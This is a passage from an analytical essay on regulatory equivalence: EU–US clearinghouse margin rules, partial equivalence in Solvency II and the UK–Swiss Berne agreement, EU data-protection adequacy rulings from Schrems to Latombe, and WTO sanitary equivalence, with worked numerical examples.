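| A is long 100 contracts and B is long 60 | 160 × 2.33*s* = 373*s* | 160 × 3.29*s* = 526*s* |

Which rule is stricter depends on what the clients hold. The American rule gives the clearinghouse almost three times as much margin when the clients hold opposite positions, but the EU rule gives it 41% more when they are on the same side, because there is nothing to offset. If client A is long 100 contracts, the American rule produces more margin once client B is short more than about 17.

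The available evidence mostly favoured the American rule. ESMA's *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013* (August 2015) reported a preliminary comparison in which one-day gross margin was "typically (but not always)" higher than two-day net margin. The comparison covered one European and one American clearinghouse, so it is weak evidence of how often the exceptions occur. CME Group, which runs a large American clearinghouse, told ESMA that gross margining left significantly more margin at the clearinghouse, even compared with a two-day net rule. CME had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its claim is consistent with the example whenever clients' positions offset each other enough.

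The EU rule was always stricter for clients with individual accounts, which EU law also required clearinghouses to offer. These accounts keep each client's positions separate from everyone else's, so margin was calculated gross, and the two-day minimum still applied. A and B would therefore need a combined margin of 526*s* whichever way B traded.

### Whose hands the margin is in

These figures count only the margin that reaches the clearinghouse. ESMA pointed out that European clearing members tended to collect two-day gross margin from their clients anyway. In the table's first row, such a member would collect 526*s*, pass on 132*s* and keep 394*s*. An American member charging the minimum would collect 373*s* and pass on all of it. The EU arrangement therefore produces more collateral in total, but the clearinghouse holds less of it.

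Which regime does better depends on which of these amounts the regulator chooses to measure. In a second paper with the same title, in December 2015, ESMA gave more weight to the margin at the clearinghouse. It reasoned that margin kept by a clearing member serves as free collateral for that member, and protects neither the clients nor the clearinghouse if the member fails. This is persuasive, because clearinghouses collect margin to survive a member's failure. Gross margin also makes it easier to move clients to another member, since the clearinghouse already holds the money for each client's position.

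But the extra collateral in the European system has some value. ESMA had acknowledged in August that if members collected only one day's margin from clients, they would be more exposed to a client's default. In an extreme case, that default could cause the member to fail too.

### Why members' own positions remained a problem

Gross margining could make up for the shorter American period only in client accounts. When a clearing member trades for itself, all the positions belong to one firm, so they offset each other under both systems. If the member is long 100 contracts after netting, the American minimum is 233*s* and the EU minimum is 329*s*. The American minimum is 29% lower whatever the member holds.

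ESMA considered one day's net margin too little to manage a default. If the margin ran out, the loss could reach members that had not defaulted, including European banks. On this point, comparing the texts of the rules led to the same conclusion as comparing their outcomes.

The American rules would still have fallen short in a wider comparison, because they also required less from the next layer of protection. After margin, a clearinghouse relies on other resources, such as its default fund. EU law required every clearinghouse to hold enough to withstand the default of the two members to which it had the largest exposures, a standard called "cover 2". The CFTC's general rule required enough for only one. The CFTC required cover 2 only of systemically important clearinghouses that were important in several jurisdictions or had a more complex risk profile.

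### The conditions in the Commission's decision

In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016), the European Commission accepted the American treatment of client accounts without conditions on the liquidation period. It found that gross collection "compensates for the difference in the liquidation period". This was reasonable for typical accounts, but the Commission left out ESMA's qualification that the result does not always hold, and it published no figures on margin.

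For the remaining gaps, the European Commission used the method ESMA proposed in 2013. American clearinghouses need CFTC approval for their internal rules, which are legally binding once approved. The Commission therefore made its equivalence finding conditional on the content of those rules, so Congress and the CFTC did not have to change American law. Only clearinghouses that the US authorities had designated as systemically important, or that had opted into the same stricter rules, were eligible.

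First, the clearinghouse had to use a two-day period for members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives. For the member with 100 contracts, this raises the minimum from 233*s* to 329*s*, which is also the EU minimum.

The next condition dealt with procyclicality, which is the tendency of margin to fall in calm markets and rise sharply in a crisis, when members may have trouble finding cash. EU law required clearinghouses to use one of three measures against it, and the American rules had no specific equivalent. An American clearinghouse now had to adopt a measure equivalent to at least one of these:

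- a buffer of at least 25% on top of calculated margin, which members can use up when requirements rise quickly
- a weight of at least 25% for periods of market stress in the data used to calculate margin
- a floor based on price volatility over the previous ten years

With the buffer, a member whose calculated margin is $100 million pays $125 million in normal times. If the calculated margin then jumps to $125 million, the clearinghouse can use the buffer to cover the increase and collect nothing more.

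Finally, the clearinghouse had to meet the cover 2 standard with money it already held. If the two largest defaults in extreme but plausible conditions would cost it $900 million and $700 million beyond the margin it had collected, it would need $1.6 billion to cover both, instead of $900 million. It also had to allow for several companies in the same group failing together.

The Commission was more flexible about liquidity. American rules did not require enough liquid resources for two defaults, but they required procedures to make committed funds available for losses beyond those from the largest default. The Commission found that this achieved an equivalent result. It did not explain why a procedure was enough for liquidity when it had insisted on the EU's number for total resources. One possible reason is that a clearinghouse with enough assets can borrow cash for a few days, but borrowing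 does not replace assets it has lost.

The margin conditions did not apply to many American agricultural futures, and a clearinghouse that cleared only these futures was also exempt from the condition on default resources. The Commission explained that these markets mainly served American businesses managing their commercial risks, had few links to the rest of the financial system, and posed negligible risk to EU clearing members.

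### What the CFTC gave in return

The Americans were also wary, because US law requires a foreign clearinghouse to register with the CFTC before clearing for American customers. Protections for customers' money in a broker's bankruptcy depend on that registration. The London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet had been registered since 2001, long before the EU adopted EMIR. The CFTC described dual registration as a foundation of the global market in cleared swaps. ESMA had pointed out in 2013 that dual registration subjected clearinghouses to two sets of rules.

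The CFTC still required European clearinghouses to register but let them meet many of its requirements by following EMIR. It compared the two sets of rules "on a requirement-by-requirement basis", as it had for swap dealers in 2013. Its findings covered financial resources, risk management, settlement and default procedures. EU law was stricter in some of these areas. For example, it required margin on OTC derivatives to cover 99.5% of expected price movements, while US rules required 99%.

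The CFTC did not accept net margining as comparable. European clearinghouses still had to collect gross margin for clients of American-registered brokers. The CFTC waived this requirement for clients of other clearing members "in an effort to promote comity", or respect for another country's authority over its own affairs. In a separate letter, CFTC staff gave limited relief for some of the clearinghouses' business outside the US.

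The CFTC also accepted EU risk management rules even though it described a weakness in them. EU law did not protect customers from losses made by a clearing member's affiliates as American law did, which potentially exposed them to losses from the group's own trading. The CFTC did not explain how the outcomes could be comparable despite this gap.

### Changing the EU's own rule

If the EU accepted one-day gross margin from American clearinghouses, European clearinghouses would still have to use two days, even for clients who chose gross accounts. ESMA calculated that these clients would have to post 41% more margin than at an American clearinghouse, and it feared that they would move their business.

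ESMA therefore proposed letting European clearinghouses offer one-day gross accounts alongside the existing two-day net accounts. Clearinghouses offering the one-day accounts would have to know who the clients were, keep the positions of a member's affiliates separate from those of its clients, and monitor exposures during the day, calling for more margin when the shortfall was large enough. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on review of EMIR standards* (2016) reports strong support among respondents. The EU was thus moving some of its own rules closer to the American ones while it judged whether the two sets were equivalent.

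### Method and bargaining

The method of comparison explains why the two sides disagreed and why one condition concerned members' own positions. If regulators had compared only the one-day and two-day periods, the American rule would have looked too weak for clients. If they had compared only gross with net margin, the EU rule would have looked too weak. They had to consider both features together, and the result still varied by account.

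Technical work is a less convincing explanation for the delay. ESMA proposed relying on internal rules in 2013, and the Commission used the same legal device in 2016. The comparison of client margins that ESMA described in August 2015 covered only two clearinghouses, which doesn't seem like two years' work. But the joint statement mentions a detailed analysis of clearinghouses' resources, and the negotiators did not publish a record of their talks, so some of the time may have gone on technical work that outsiders can't see.

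Reciprocity probably explains part of the delay. In 2013 ESMA noted that American authorities were not making lasting use of their system for recognising foreign clearinghouses. By 2016 the CFTC had agreed to use it. The European Commission made its finding on reciprocity the day before the CFTC voted, on the basis that the CFTC "may" grant substituted compliance. That timing fits an exchange of promises better than an assessment of how the American system worked in practice.

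Competition mattered too. *European Commission adopts equivalence decision for central counterparties (‘CCPs’) in USA* (2016), a press release reproduced by PubAffairs Bruxelles, says the decision would ensure high standards on both sides "at a comparable level of cost to their participants". Comparable cost has some bearing on safety, because clearinghouses that compete by charging less margin may end up with too little, but it is not one of EMIR's three criteria.

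The treatment of agriculture shows most clearly that the two sides bargained. In the joint statement, Hill and Massad justified the exemption for agricultural contracts partly by the contracts' importance to American "farmers and ranchers", which has no bearing on the risk to European banks. The Commission generally limited the exemption to contracts with delivery outside the EU, but made an exception for coffee. A contract could also lose the exemption if EU counterparties accounted for most of the clearing and a European clearinghouse offered the same contract. The risk to EU firms would be the same whether or not the American clearinghouse had a European competitor.

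## Can a regulator accept only part of a foreign regime?

The clearinghouse settlement was a partial acceptance, because it came with conditions and left out the clearinghouses that the SEC supervised. A regulator can limit what it accepts by category of rule, type of firm or activity, and can set an end date or attach conditions. Many decisions combine several of these limits.

### Limits by rule, firm and activity

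Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers, divides equivalence by category of rule. It requires insurers to hold enough capital to pay claims even after heavy losses, and it applies to groups as well as single companies. *International relations and equivalence*, a page from the EU's insurance and pensions authority (EIOPA), lists three areas in which the European Commission can separately accept a country's rules: reinsurance (insurance for insurers), the supervision of whole groups, and the solvency calculation for foreign insurers that belong to EU groups.

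Six of the eight jurisdictions on EIOPA's list have equivalence only for the solvency calculation. Brazil is one of them, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) 2015/2290* (2015). An EU group with a Brazilian subsidiary can use figures calculated under Brazilian rules for that subsidiary when it calculates the whole group's capital. But Brazilian reinsurers don't get the same treatment as European ones, and EU supervisors don't have to rely on Brazil's supervision of groups.

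The original version of that decision also covered Bermuda, but not its captive insurers, which companies own to insure their own risks. Bermuda has separate rules for captives, which EIOPA had not assessed, so the exclusion doesn't mean that those rules were inadequate. The EU's decision on data protection in Canada is similarly limited to commercial organisations, so a European company can't rely on it to send personal data to a Canadian government department.

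Under the Berne Financial Services Agreement, the UK and Switzerland accept each other's rules activity by activity. They signed it in December 2023, and it entered into force on January 1, 2026, according to Huertas, in *Berne meets Basel via Brussels*. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, promoted it in *The Berne Financial Services Agreement* (2023) as an outcomes-based agreement that "does away with line-by-line equivalence assessments". In a clause that Lowet quotes, each country finds that the other's rules and supervision "achieve equivalent outcomes" for financial stability, market integrity and the protection of investors and consumers. The finding applies only within the scope of the agreement and its annexes, each of which covers one sector.

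The annexes let British insurers sell certain types of insurance to large Swiss clients under British rules, while Swiss firms can offer certain investment services to British clients under Swiss rules. Each country accepts the other's general rules for clearinghouses, but British regulators still assess each Swiss clearinghouse. In corporate banking and asset management, the countries mainly promised to preserve the access that firms already had.

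Because of this imbalance, a firm learns little from the general finding about outcomes and has to read the annex for its own sector. The imbalance doesn't mean that one country's rules are worse. British investment firms, for example, already had wide access to Switzerland, so the Swiss had less to offer them.

### How long is provisional?

Solvency II also has two kinds of equivalence with a time limit. The Commission's 2015 decision on Brazil and other countries was "provisional", which meant that it lasted ten years from January 1, 2016. The relevant article of the Solvency II Directive, *Equivalence concerning related third-country insurance and re-insurance undertakings*, allows such a decision even for a country that fails the criteria for full equivalence. The country has to meet five easier criteria:

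- it has a regime that could pass the full test, or may adopt one
- its solvency rules take account of risk and include requirements on reporting and transparency
- its law allows supervisors to cooperate and share confidential information with EU authorities
- its supervision is independent
- its supervisors have a duty of professional secrecy

These criteria concern the design of the regime and its supervision, so a country can meet them all even if its insurers hold much less capital than EU insurers with the same risks.

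To qualify for provisional equivalence, the directive requires only that a country "may" adopt a suitable regime, although EIOPA describes the status as available to countries that are making progress towards full equivalence. The directive also allows renewals for further ten-year periods. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Decision (EU) …/… on the renewal of the determination* (2025) extends the status for Brazil, Japan and Mexico until the end of 2035. Japan was introducing a new solvency regime, so a provisional decision made sense. The case for Brazil is weaker, because the Commission's description of its capital rules had barely changed since 2015. A country can apparently stay provisionally equivalent for twenty years without getting much closer to full equivalence.

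There is still a reasonable argument for these decisions, because without them an EU group must hold capital for its Brazilian subsidiary by EU standards, while local competitors need only meet Brazilian ones. But if Brazilian rules require too little capital, the group may have to rescue the subsidiary with money that also protects policyholders in Europe.

"Temporary" equivalence had a firmer deadline. It was available for reinsurance and group supervision until the end of 2020, with a possible one-year extension. Japan had it for reinsurance until it expired. EIOPA and the Japanese regulator explained that the expiry was due to the two sides' mismatched timetables and had nothing to do with the quality of Japanese supervision.

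### Rules that depend on one another

Accepting one part of a regime can be dangerous if that part relies on another. A solvency regime, for example, specifies how much capital an insurer needs and what counts as capital. In an invented case, Country A requires €100 million and counts only shareholders' money. Country B requires €140 million but also counts long-term debts that the insurer repays only after paying policyholders. An insurer with €90 million of shareholders' money and €40 million of such debts would fail both countries' tests, but it would pass if Country A accepted B's definition of capital and kept its own €100 million requirement.

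| Rules applied | Capital required | Capital that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's | €100 million | €90 million | Fails |
| Country B's | €140 million | €130 million | Fails |
| A's requirement with B's definition | €100 million | €130 million | Passes |

The insurer fails each country's own rules, but it passes comfortably if A's regulator accepts B's definition of capital but keeps A's capital requirement. B can use a generous definition because it requires more capital. Solvency II avoids this mistake by taking both the requirement and the definition from the foreign country's law.

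A capital requirement can also depend on what supervisors do when an insurer falls below it. American states set four levels of required capital, and falling below each one leads to a different intervention. Supervisors may already be intervening in an insurer that meets only the lowest level, because it has missed the other three. In 2015 EIOPA advised that EU groups should use the highest level when a country has several.

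### Choosing the lighter rule

Firms can create the same problem on purpose. Suppose two countries each have ten rules, five of which cost a firm €2 million a year and five €1 million, and each rule that is expensive in one country is cheap in the other. Following either country's full set of rules costs €15 million a year, but a firm that can choose the cheaper version of each rule pays only €10 million. If the expensive rules are also the stricter ones, its customers get less protection than either country intended.

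Under the Berne agreement, the parties to an OTC derivative can follow either the British or the Swiss version of certain risk-reduction rules instead of both. This is safe if they take one country's rules as a set. If they could choose rule by rule, they could end up with the weaker version of each.

A regulator can prevent this by making a firm choose either the foreign rules or the domestic ones for all the business concerned. The SEC required this choice for most rules that apply to a dealer as a whole. A regulator can also link conditions, so that a firm may use one foreign rule only if it also follows another.

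Solvency II links the use of foreign capital rules to how a group adds up its capital. The Dutch central bank, DNB (2015), says the restriction on using local rules is partly meant to prevent "intra-group supervisory arbitrage", which means moving risks within a group to wherever supervision is lightest.

In a simplified example, an EU group needs €100 million of capital for its European business, and its foreign subsidiary needs €60 million under EU rules or €45 million under local rules. If the group calculates its capital as though it were one company, it might need only €130 million under EU rules instead of €160 million, because both businesses are unlikely to have their worst losses at once. It can use the local figure only if it calculates the two requirements separately and adds them together, which gives €145 million without the €30 million reduction. The group's supervisor decides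 which method to use after consulting the parent company, so the group can't simply pick the one that requires less capital.

Linking largely unrelated rules can also magnify the effects of a small failure. MUFG Securities EMEA, for example, lost several permissions because it had not kept quarterly records. It makes more sense to link rules only where one makes up for a weakness in another.

### What makes a good category?

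Commissioner O'Malia and the regulators who wrote the 2013 understandings favoured comparing broad categories of rules. A category can be broad enough to include rules that make up for each other's weaknesses, but narrow enough that good rules elsewhere in the regime don't hide a serious gap.

But these advantages depend on well-drawn categories. A category is well drawn if its rules serve one objective and a regulator can judge them without the rest of the regime. To test the second condition, the regulator can ask whether changing a rule outside the category could alter its finding about the category. If so, that rule belongs inside. The exception is supervision, which the regulator has to check for every category because any rule can fail if nobody enforces it.

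The solvency calculation does well on this test. Its rules serve one objective, ensuring that an insurer can pay claims after heavy losses. The category covers the insurer's balance sheet, the capital requirement and the definition of capital, so it includes all the parts that can offset each other. If the foreign country changed its rules on handling customer complaints, insurers would be just as solvent. Even a scheme to compensate policyholders would reduce the harm from an insurer's failure without making failure less likely.

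Record-keeping is a poor category, although rulebooks often use it, because it groups rules that have a similar form but different objectives. A record of telephone calls helps an inspector find fraud, while a record of liquid assets shows whether a firm can pay its debts. A regulator also can't tell whether a firm keeps the right records without knowing which rules those records help enforce. If a foreign country loosened its definition of capital, its firms could keep equally good records of a less useful number. The SEC ran into this problem and tied certain records to the capital rules they supported. It would be simpler to put each record-keeping rule in the same category as the rule it supports.

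Categories are therefore not always the best unit. A regulator could instead start with the provision it wants to replace, add any rule that could change that provision's effect, and repeat until there are no more to add. For a duty to file a copy of an existing document, it may not need to add anything. For the capital requirement, it has to add the definition of capital and the balance sheet rules, and together these make a category. If the regulator keeps finding more connections, it may have to judge the whole regime. The chapters of a rulebook are a convenient place to start, but they are arranged for readers and may not show which rules depend on each other.

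### When conditions amount to a second rulebook

Conditions can close the gaps in a partial acceptance, but enough of them can leave a firm complying with both regimes. The number of conditions doesn't reliably show when this happens. Suppose a firm already follows its home rules and would spend another €10 million a year to follow the regulator's domestic rules. Ten conditions that each require it to send a copy of an existing document might cost €1 million in total, leaving a saving of €9 million. A single condition requiring it to recalculate its whole balance sheet under the domestic rules might cost €8 million, leaving only €2 million.

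The Berne conditions add fairly little work for Swiss investment firms, which can still rely largely on Swiss rules and supervision. A firm must be authorised at home for the services it offers and appear on a register, according to *Berne Financial Services Agreement for UK and Swiss firms*, a guide from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. HM Treasury says wealthy individuals must also receive appropriate disclosures.

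A condition can remove the benefit of accepting foreign rules. Under Solvency II, EIOPA says, equivalence for the solvency calculation saves foreign subsidiaries from recalculating their data under EU rules. If the Commission accepted Brazil's rules on condition that Brazilian subsidiaries also produced Solvency II figures, they would still have to do that recalculation. The SEC's liquid assets test came closer to this kind of duplication than the Berne conditions did, although it was simpler than the full American calculation.

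An expensive condition may still be justified if the gap is serious. But when a condition requires the same result as the domestic rule, measured in the same way, the regulator has in effect refused to accept the foreign rule. It could instead leave the foreign rule out of its decision and apply the domestic rule directly. The firm would have about the same amount of work, but a mistake under the domestic rule would not automatically end its permission to use the foreign rules the regulator had accepted.

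## What does "essentially equivalent" mean in EU data protection law?

The European Commission also judges foreign rules on personal data, but the EU's highest court has overturned two of its findings. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the Commission can find that a country gives personal data "adequate" protection. Companies can then send data there without further authorisation, according to IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Without an adequacy decision, they need another safeguard, such as standard privacy clauses in a contract.

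An adequacy decision can be partial, as Canada's is. The Commission has adopted three decisions on the United States, for Safe Harbour in 2000, Privacy Shield in 2016 and the current EU–US Data Privacy Framework in 2023. Each covered only organisations that signed up to a set of privacy principles.

### Different means, same protection

Under Safe Harbour, American companies certified that they followed the principles, and 3,246 had done so by September 2013. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed large-scale American surveillance, an Austrian Facebook user named Max Schrems asked Ireland's data protection commissioner to stop Facebook from sending his data to the US. The commissioner refused because he saw no evidence that the National Security Agency had looked at Schrems's data, and because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate.

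The Irish High Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gave judgment in *Schrems* (2015), usually called Schrems I. EU law did not define "adequate" protection, so the Court held that it means a foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The protection need not be identical, and the country may use different means, but those means must "prove, in practice, effective". The Commission must therefore examine both the content of the foreign rules and how the country secures compliance with them.

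So far this is an ordinary outcomes-based test. The Court made it stricter by giving the Commission less discretion than usual, because privacy is a fundamental right and a bad decision could affect many people.

Safe Harbour failed because its principles bound companies but not the American government, and gave way whenever US national security or law enforcement required it. The Commission's decision approving it contained no finding that American law limited the government's access to the data or gave Europeans effective legal protection against it. The Court struck the decision down without examining the privacy principles, so better rules for companies would not have changed the outcome.

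The Court did not need to decide whether American law was adequate, because the Commission had not shown that it was. But the Court did cite the Commission's own 2013 reports, which had found that American authorities could use the data beyond what was strictly necessary and that the people concerned had no legal redress.

### Two requirements that could not offset each other

The second case, the CJEU's *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), is known as Schrems II. This time the Court examined American surveillance law in detail and applied two requirements from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

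The first was proportionality, which means a government may interfere with privacy only as far as strictly necessary. The Court reasoned that a law permitting surveillance must itself set clear and precise limits, including when and on what conditions the authorities may act, because people otherwise have no reliable protection against abuse.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows American agencies to monitor non-Americans abroad. According to the passages reproduced on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal website, the Court found no sign that Section 702 limited this power or provided guarantees for the non-Americans it might affect. The Court also examined Executive Order 12333, a presidential order under which agencies collect intelligence abroad, and a later directive that restricted surveillance. It concluded that, even with the directive, neither Section 702 nor the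 order met the minimum requirements, partly because the directive gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

The other requirement was redress, because the Charter entitles people to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The Commission knew that American law gave Europeans limited access to the courts, and it relied on an ombudsperson in the State Department to make up for this. The Court was willing to consider that substitute, but it insisted that people be able to go before an independent body to see their data, or have it corrected or erased. It rejected the mechanism because the ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection from dismissal, and had no evident power to bind the intelligence agencies.

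A country can therefore replace one kind of remedy with another, but it can't use good remedies to make up for missing limits on surveillance, or strict limits to make up for missing remedies. If the law allows almost unlimited surveillance, even an excellent tribunal will find that the surveillance was lawful. Agencies may ignore strict limits if nobody can complain. The client accounts in the clearinghouse dispute were different because both disputed rules affected the same pool of margin.

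The Court also compared a wide range of law. Schrems's complaint concerned a commercial transfer of data between two Facebook companies, yet the outcome depended on US intelligence law. If the Court had compared only the rules for companies, the United States would have had a better chance of being found essentially equivalent.

### Is a list of required elements still an outcomes test?

The EU's national data protection authorities set out what they expect of a foreign regime in a document called the adequacy referential, which they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They explained that their aim was to identify the core of EU law, not to have other countries mirror it point by point. The main elements are:

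- rules for using data, including a lawful basis, a specific purpose, limits on storage, security and transparency
- rights for people to see, correct and erase their data, and to object to its use
- restrictions on sending the data on to another country
- an independent supervisory authority, good compliance in practice, and redress for individuals
- for government access, clear rules, proportionality, independent oversight and effective remedies

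There are further elements for particular uses, such as decisions made entirely by computer.

A list like this is compatible with judging by outcomes if a country can satisfy each element in its own way. For example, the GDPR gives people a general right not to be subject to significant decisions made only by automated processing. A line-by-line comparison would have found no such general right in the United States, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted American rules for particular sectors, such as home loans and employment, according to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*.

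But the list makes the test less flexible in two ways. A country has to satisfy every element, however well it does on the others. Some elements also require particular institutions rather than results, so a country that protected privacy well without an independent supervisory authority would still fall short.

The case for requiring institutions is strongest for secret surveillance, because people rarely find out about it. Schrems could not show that anyone had read his data, but the Court held that an interference with privacy doesn't require harm to the person. The outcome it wanted was an enforceable guarantee against abuse, and a court can check the law for one without knowing how many abuses have occurred.

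*Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems*, an academic article, criticises EU law for concentrating on "legalistic mechanisms" instead of protection in practice. The criticism fits Schrems II, in which the Court examined laws and presidential orders but did not compare how often American and European agencies misuse data. That comparison would be more informative, but nobody outside the agencies could make it reliably.

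### What the General Court accepted in Latombe

In October 2022 President Biden issued Executive Order 14086, which placed new limits on American intelligence agencies. The Attorney General then made a regulation governing a new body, the Data Protection Review Court. The Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework on this basis in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul it, and lost on September 3, 2025.

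Under the new system, a civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence first examines a complaint, and the Review Court can then review and change the officer's decision. This redress mechanism differs from the previous one mainly on the points that troubled the Court of Justice in 2020.

| | Ombudsperson (rejected in 2020) | Data Protection Review Court (accepted in 2025) |
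|---|---|---|
| Place in government | State Department | Created by the Attorney General, under rules against interference |
| Protection from dismissal | No particular guarantees | Only the Attorney General can dismiss a judge, and only for a valid reason |
| Power over intelligence agencies | No evident power to bind them | Binding decisions |

Latombe argued that the Review Court was not a tribunal "established by law", because the executive had created it without an act of Congress. The General Court replied that the form of the legal text was not decisive. According to the CJEU's digest of the case, the test was whether the text gave the judges enough independence from the executive. Chambers' *EU General Court Upholds the EU-US Data Privacy Framework* adds that the remedy could come from any "body" that offered essentially equivalent guarantees, even one outside the ordinary courts.

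Latombe also objected that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court decided that review by the Review Court after collection was sufficient. Pingen and Wahl (2025), in *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, note that the executive order allows bulk collection only for approved intelligence priorities that targeted collection can't meet. The General Court left Section 702 out of its analysis because that law does not concern bulk collection, so it said little about one of the two powers that the Court of Justice had found too broad.

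The General Court was right that independence doesn't require an act of Congress. But the judges' protection rests on an executive order, which a president can revoke much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The court answered that the Commission must monitor American law and can suspend its decision if the safeguards disappear. That limits the damage from a change, but a tribunal is less independent if the government it reviews can remove them so quickly.

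The date at which a court assesses the facts also matters. In Schrems I, the Court of Justice held that courts must take account of events after the Commission's decision. The General Court instead assessed American law as it stood in July 2023, which EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, describes as a departure from that standard. Between that date and the judgment, President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the board that the Attorney General consults before appointing judges to the Review Court. The reason for the different approach may be procedural, since Latombe asked the General Court directly to annul the decision, while both Schrems cases came from an Irish court.

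Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds. They concern the rules for appointing and dismissing the judges, the lack of a formal law establishing the Review Court, the lack of prior approval for bulk collection, and the president's power to secretly update the permitted purposes of bulk collection.

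The appeal was still pending in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). By then more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework, and Schrems's lawyers were drafting another challenge. That challenge will rely on a US Supreme Court ruling that allowed the president to remove, without cause, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' privacy promises. US and EU officials say the ruling has no practical effect on the framework.

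### What the courts add

The Commission calls its financial equivalence decisions discretionary, but EU courts can in principle review them too, since all acts of EU institutions must comply with EU law. When the Commission approves a foreign clearinghouse regime, it must apply criteria that EU legislators wrote and can change. Its approval of a data protection regime must also satisfy the Charter, which ordinary legislation can't override. The Commission and the American government therefore can't agree to less than the Charter requires, however much trade depends on a deal.

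Individuals can also start the process. Schrems needed only a Facebook account and a complaint to a national authority, which must examine such a complaint even if the Commission has already found the foreign country's protection adequate.

The courts mostly review positive findings, though. People can challenge a positive finding because it exposes their data to foreign authorities, but a refusal exposes nobody's data. The courts therefore stop the Commission from accepting weak regimes but do little for a country with good rules that the Commission ignores.

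### Does the EU ask more of others than of its members?

Critics often say the EU holds the United States to a standard it doesn't apply to its own member states. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If a European intelligence agency taps a cable itself, the Court of Justice generally can't test that surveillance against the Charter, although it tested American surveillance in Schrems II. Companies can also send personal data from one member state to another without anyone first checking the second country's surveillance laws.

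The best reply is that the Court had already applied its test to the EU's own law. It took the strict-necessity standard in Schrems I from *Digital Rights Ireland*, a 2014 judgment in which it struck down the EU's directive on storing telephone and internet records. In October 2020, three months after Schrems II, the Court also limited member states' power to make telecommunications companies store such records, even for national security.

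The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court whose rulings bind every EU member, can hear cases about surveillance that agencies carry out themselves. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, it ruled against British bulk interception, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception in advance.

Since the Latombe judgment, critics have also made the opposite complaint. In his appeal, Latombe relies on the British case to argue that the General Court asked too little of the United States when it accepted bulk collection without prior approval. Pingen and Wahl draw a similar contrast with the Court of Justice's rulings on judges in Poland, which took a stricter view of judicial independence.

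The reply answers much of the criticism about standards, but not the criticism about consequences. When a court rules against a member state's surveillance, the state has to change its law, and companies can keep sending data there in the meantime. Companies immediately lost their legal basis for sending data to the United States under Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield when the Court of Justice struck them down.

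## When does WTO law treat different product rules as equivalent?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to limit how they restrict each other's goods. Under WTO law, if an exporting country proves that its food safety rules give the level of protection the importing country has chosen, the importing country must accept them. This puts food-exporting countries in a stronger position, at least formally, than countries with good financial or privacy rules, which can't force the European Commission to accept those rules.

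### A duty to consider and a duty to accept

WTO law sets a weaker equivalence requirement for most products. Article 2.7 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are binding rules about a product's characteristics, such as the brightness of a car's headlights. Under Article 2.7, as set out in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, members "shall give positive consideration" to accepting each other's technical regulations as equivalent. The importing country has to accept foreign regulations only if it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the objectives of its own.

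Governments have hardly tested Article 2.7 in WTO disputes, partly because of its wording. A government that seriously considers a request and then refuses it has probably complied with the article. Even if the exporting country won a case, it might get only a second review of its request.

Article 4 of the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement) imposes the stronger duty. The agreement covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as contaminated food, pests and disease. An importing member "shall accept" an exporting member's measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, if the exporting member "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importing member's "appropriate level" of protection.

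Article 4 also does not let a country demand reciprocity. The legal scholar Regan (2012), in *United States*, notes that the SPS Agreement never mentions mutual recognition. If country A's standard is stricter than country B's, B must accept A's standard, but A need not accept B's. B would break WTO law if it accepted A's standard only on condition that A accepted B's. EMIR, by contrast, makes reciprocity one of the criteria for accepting a country's clearinghouse rules.

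### Who has to prove what

Under Article 4, the exporting country must supply enough scientific evidence to show that its measure works and give the importing country reasonable access for inspection and testing, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's copy of the agreement. If the evidence is incomplete, the importing country can refuse to recognize the measure as equivalent.

Because this burden is so heavy, *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024) describes Article 4 as giving importing countries a conditional right to refuse equivalence. Collecting the evidence takes time and money, which developing countries in particular may lack. The two regulators may also measure safety differently or disagree about how much weight to give a study.

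The appropriate level of protection is the amount of risk the importing country will tolerate. Each country chooses its own level but must take scientific evidence and economic factors into account. In a dispute over Australia's restrictions on imported salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country may express its level in words or numbers, as long as the level is clear enough.

Rules are much easier to compare when their effects can be measured. Regan gives the example of a country that requires milk producers to heat milk to a set temperature for a set time to kill bacteria. An exporting country heats its milk to a lower temperature for longer. The two rules have different texts, but a laboratory can check whether they are equally effective at killing bacteria.

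Suppose that heating milk kills 90% of a harmful species of bacteria every 3 seconds at 72°C and every 30 seconds at 65°C. If *D* is the time needed to kill 90%, the share that survives after time *t* is 10^(−*t*/*D*). The importing country requires 15 seconds at 72°C, which leaves one bacterium in 100,000 alive. It wants the milk to contain no more than one of these bacteria per ten litres.

| Milk | Bacteria per litre before heating | Share surviving | Bacteria per litre after heating |
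|---|---|---|---|
| Importing country: 15 seconds at 72°C | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Exporter 1: 150 seconds at 65°C | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
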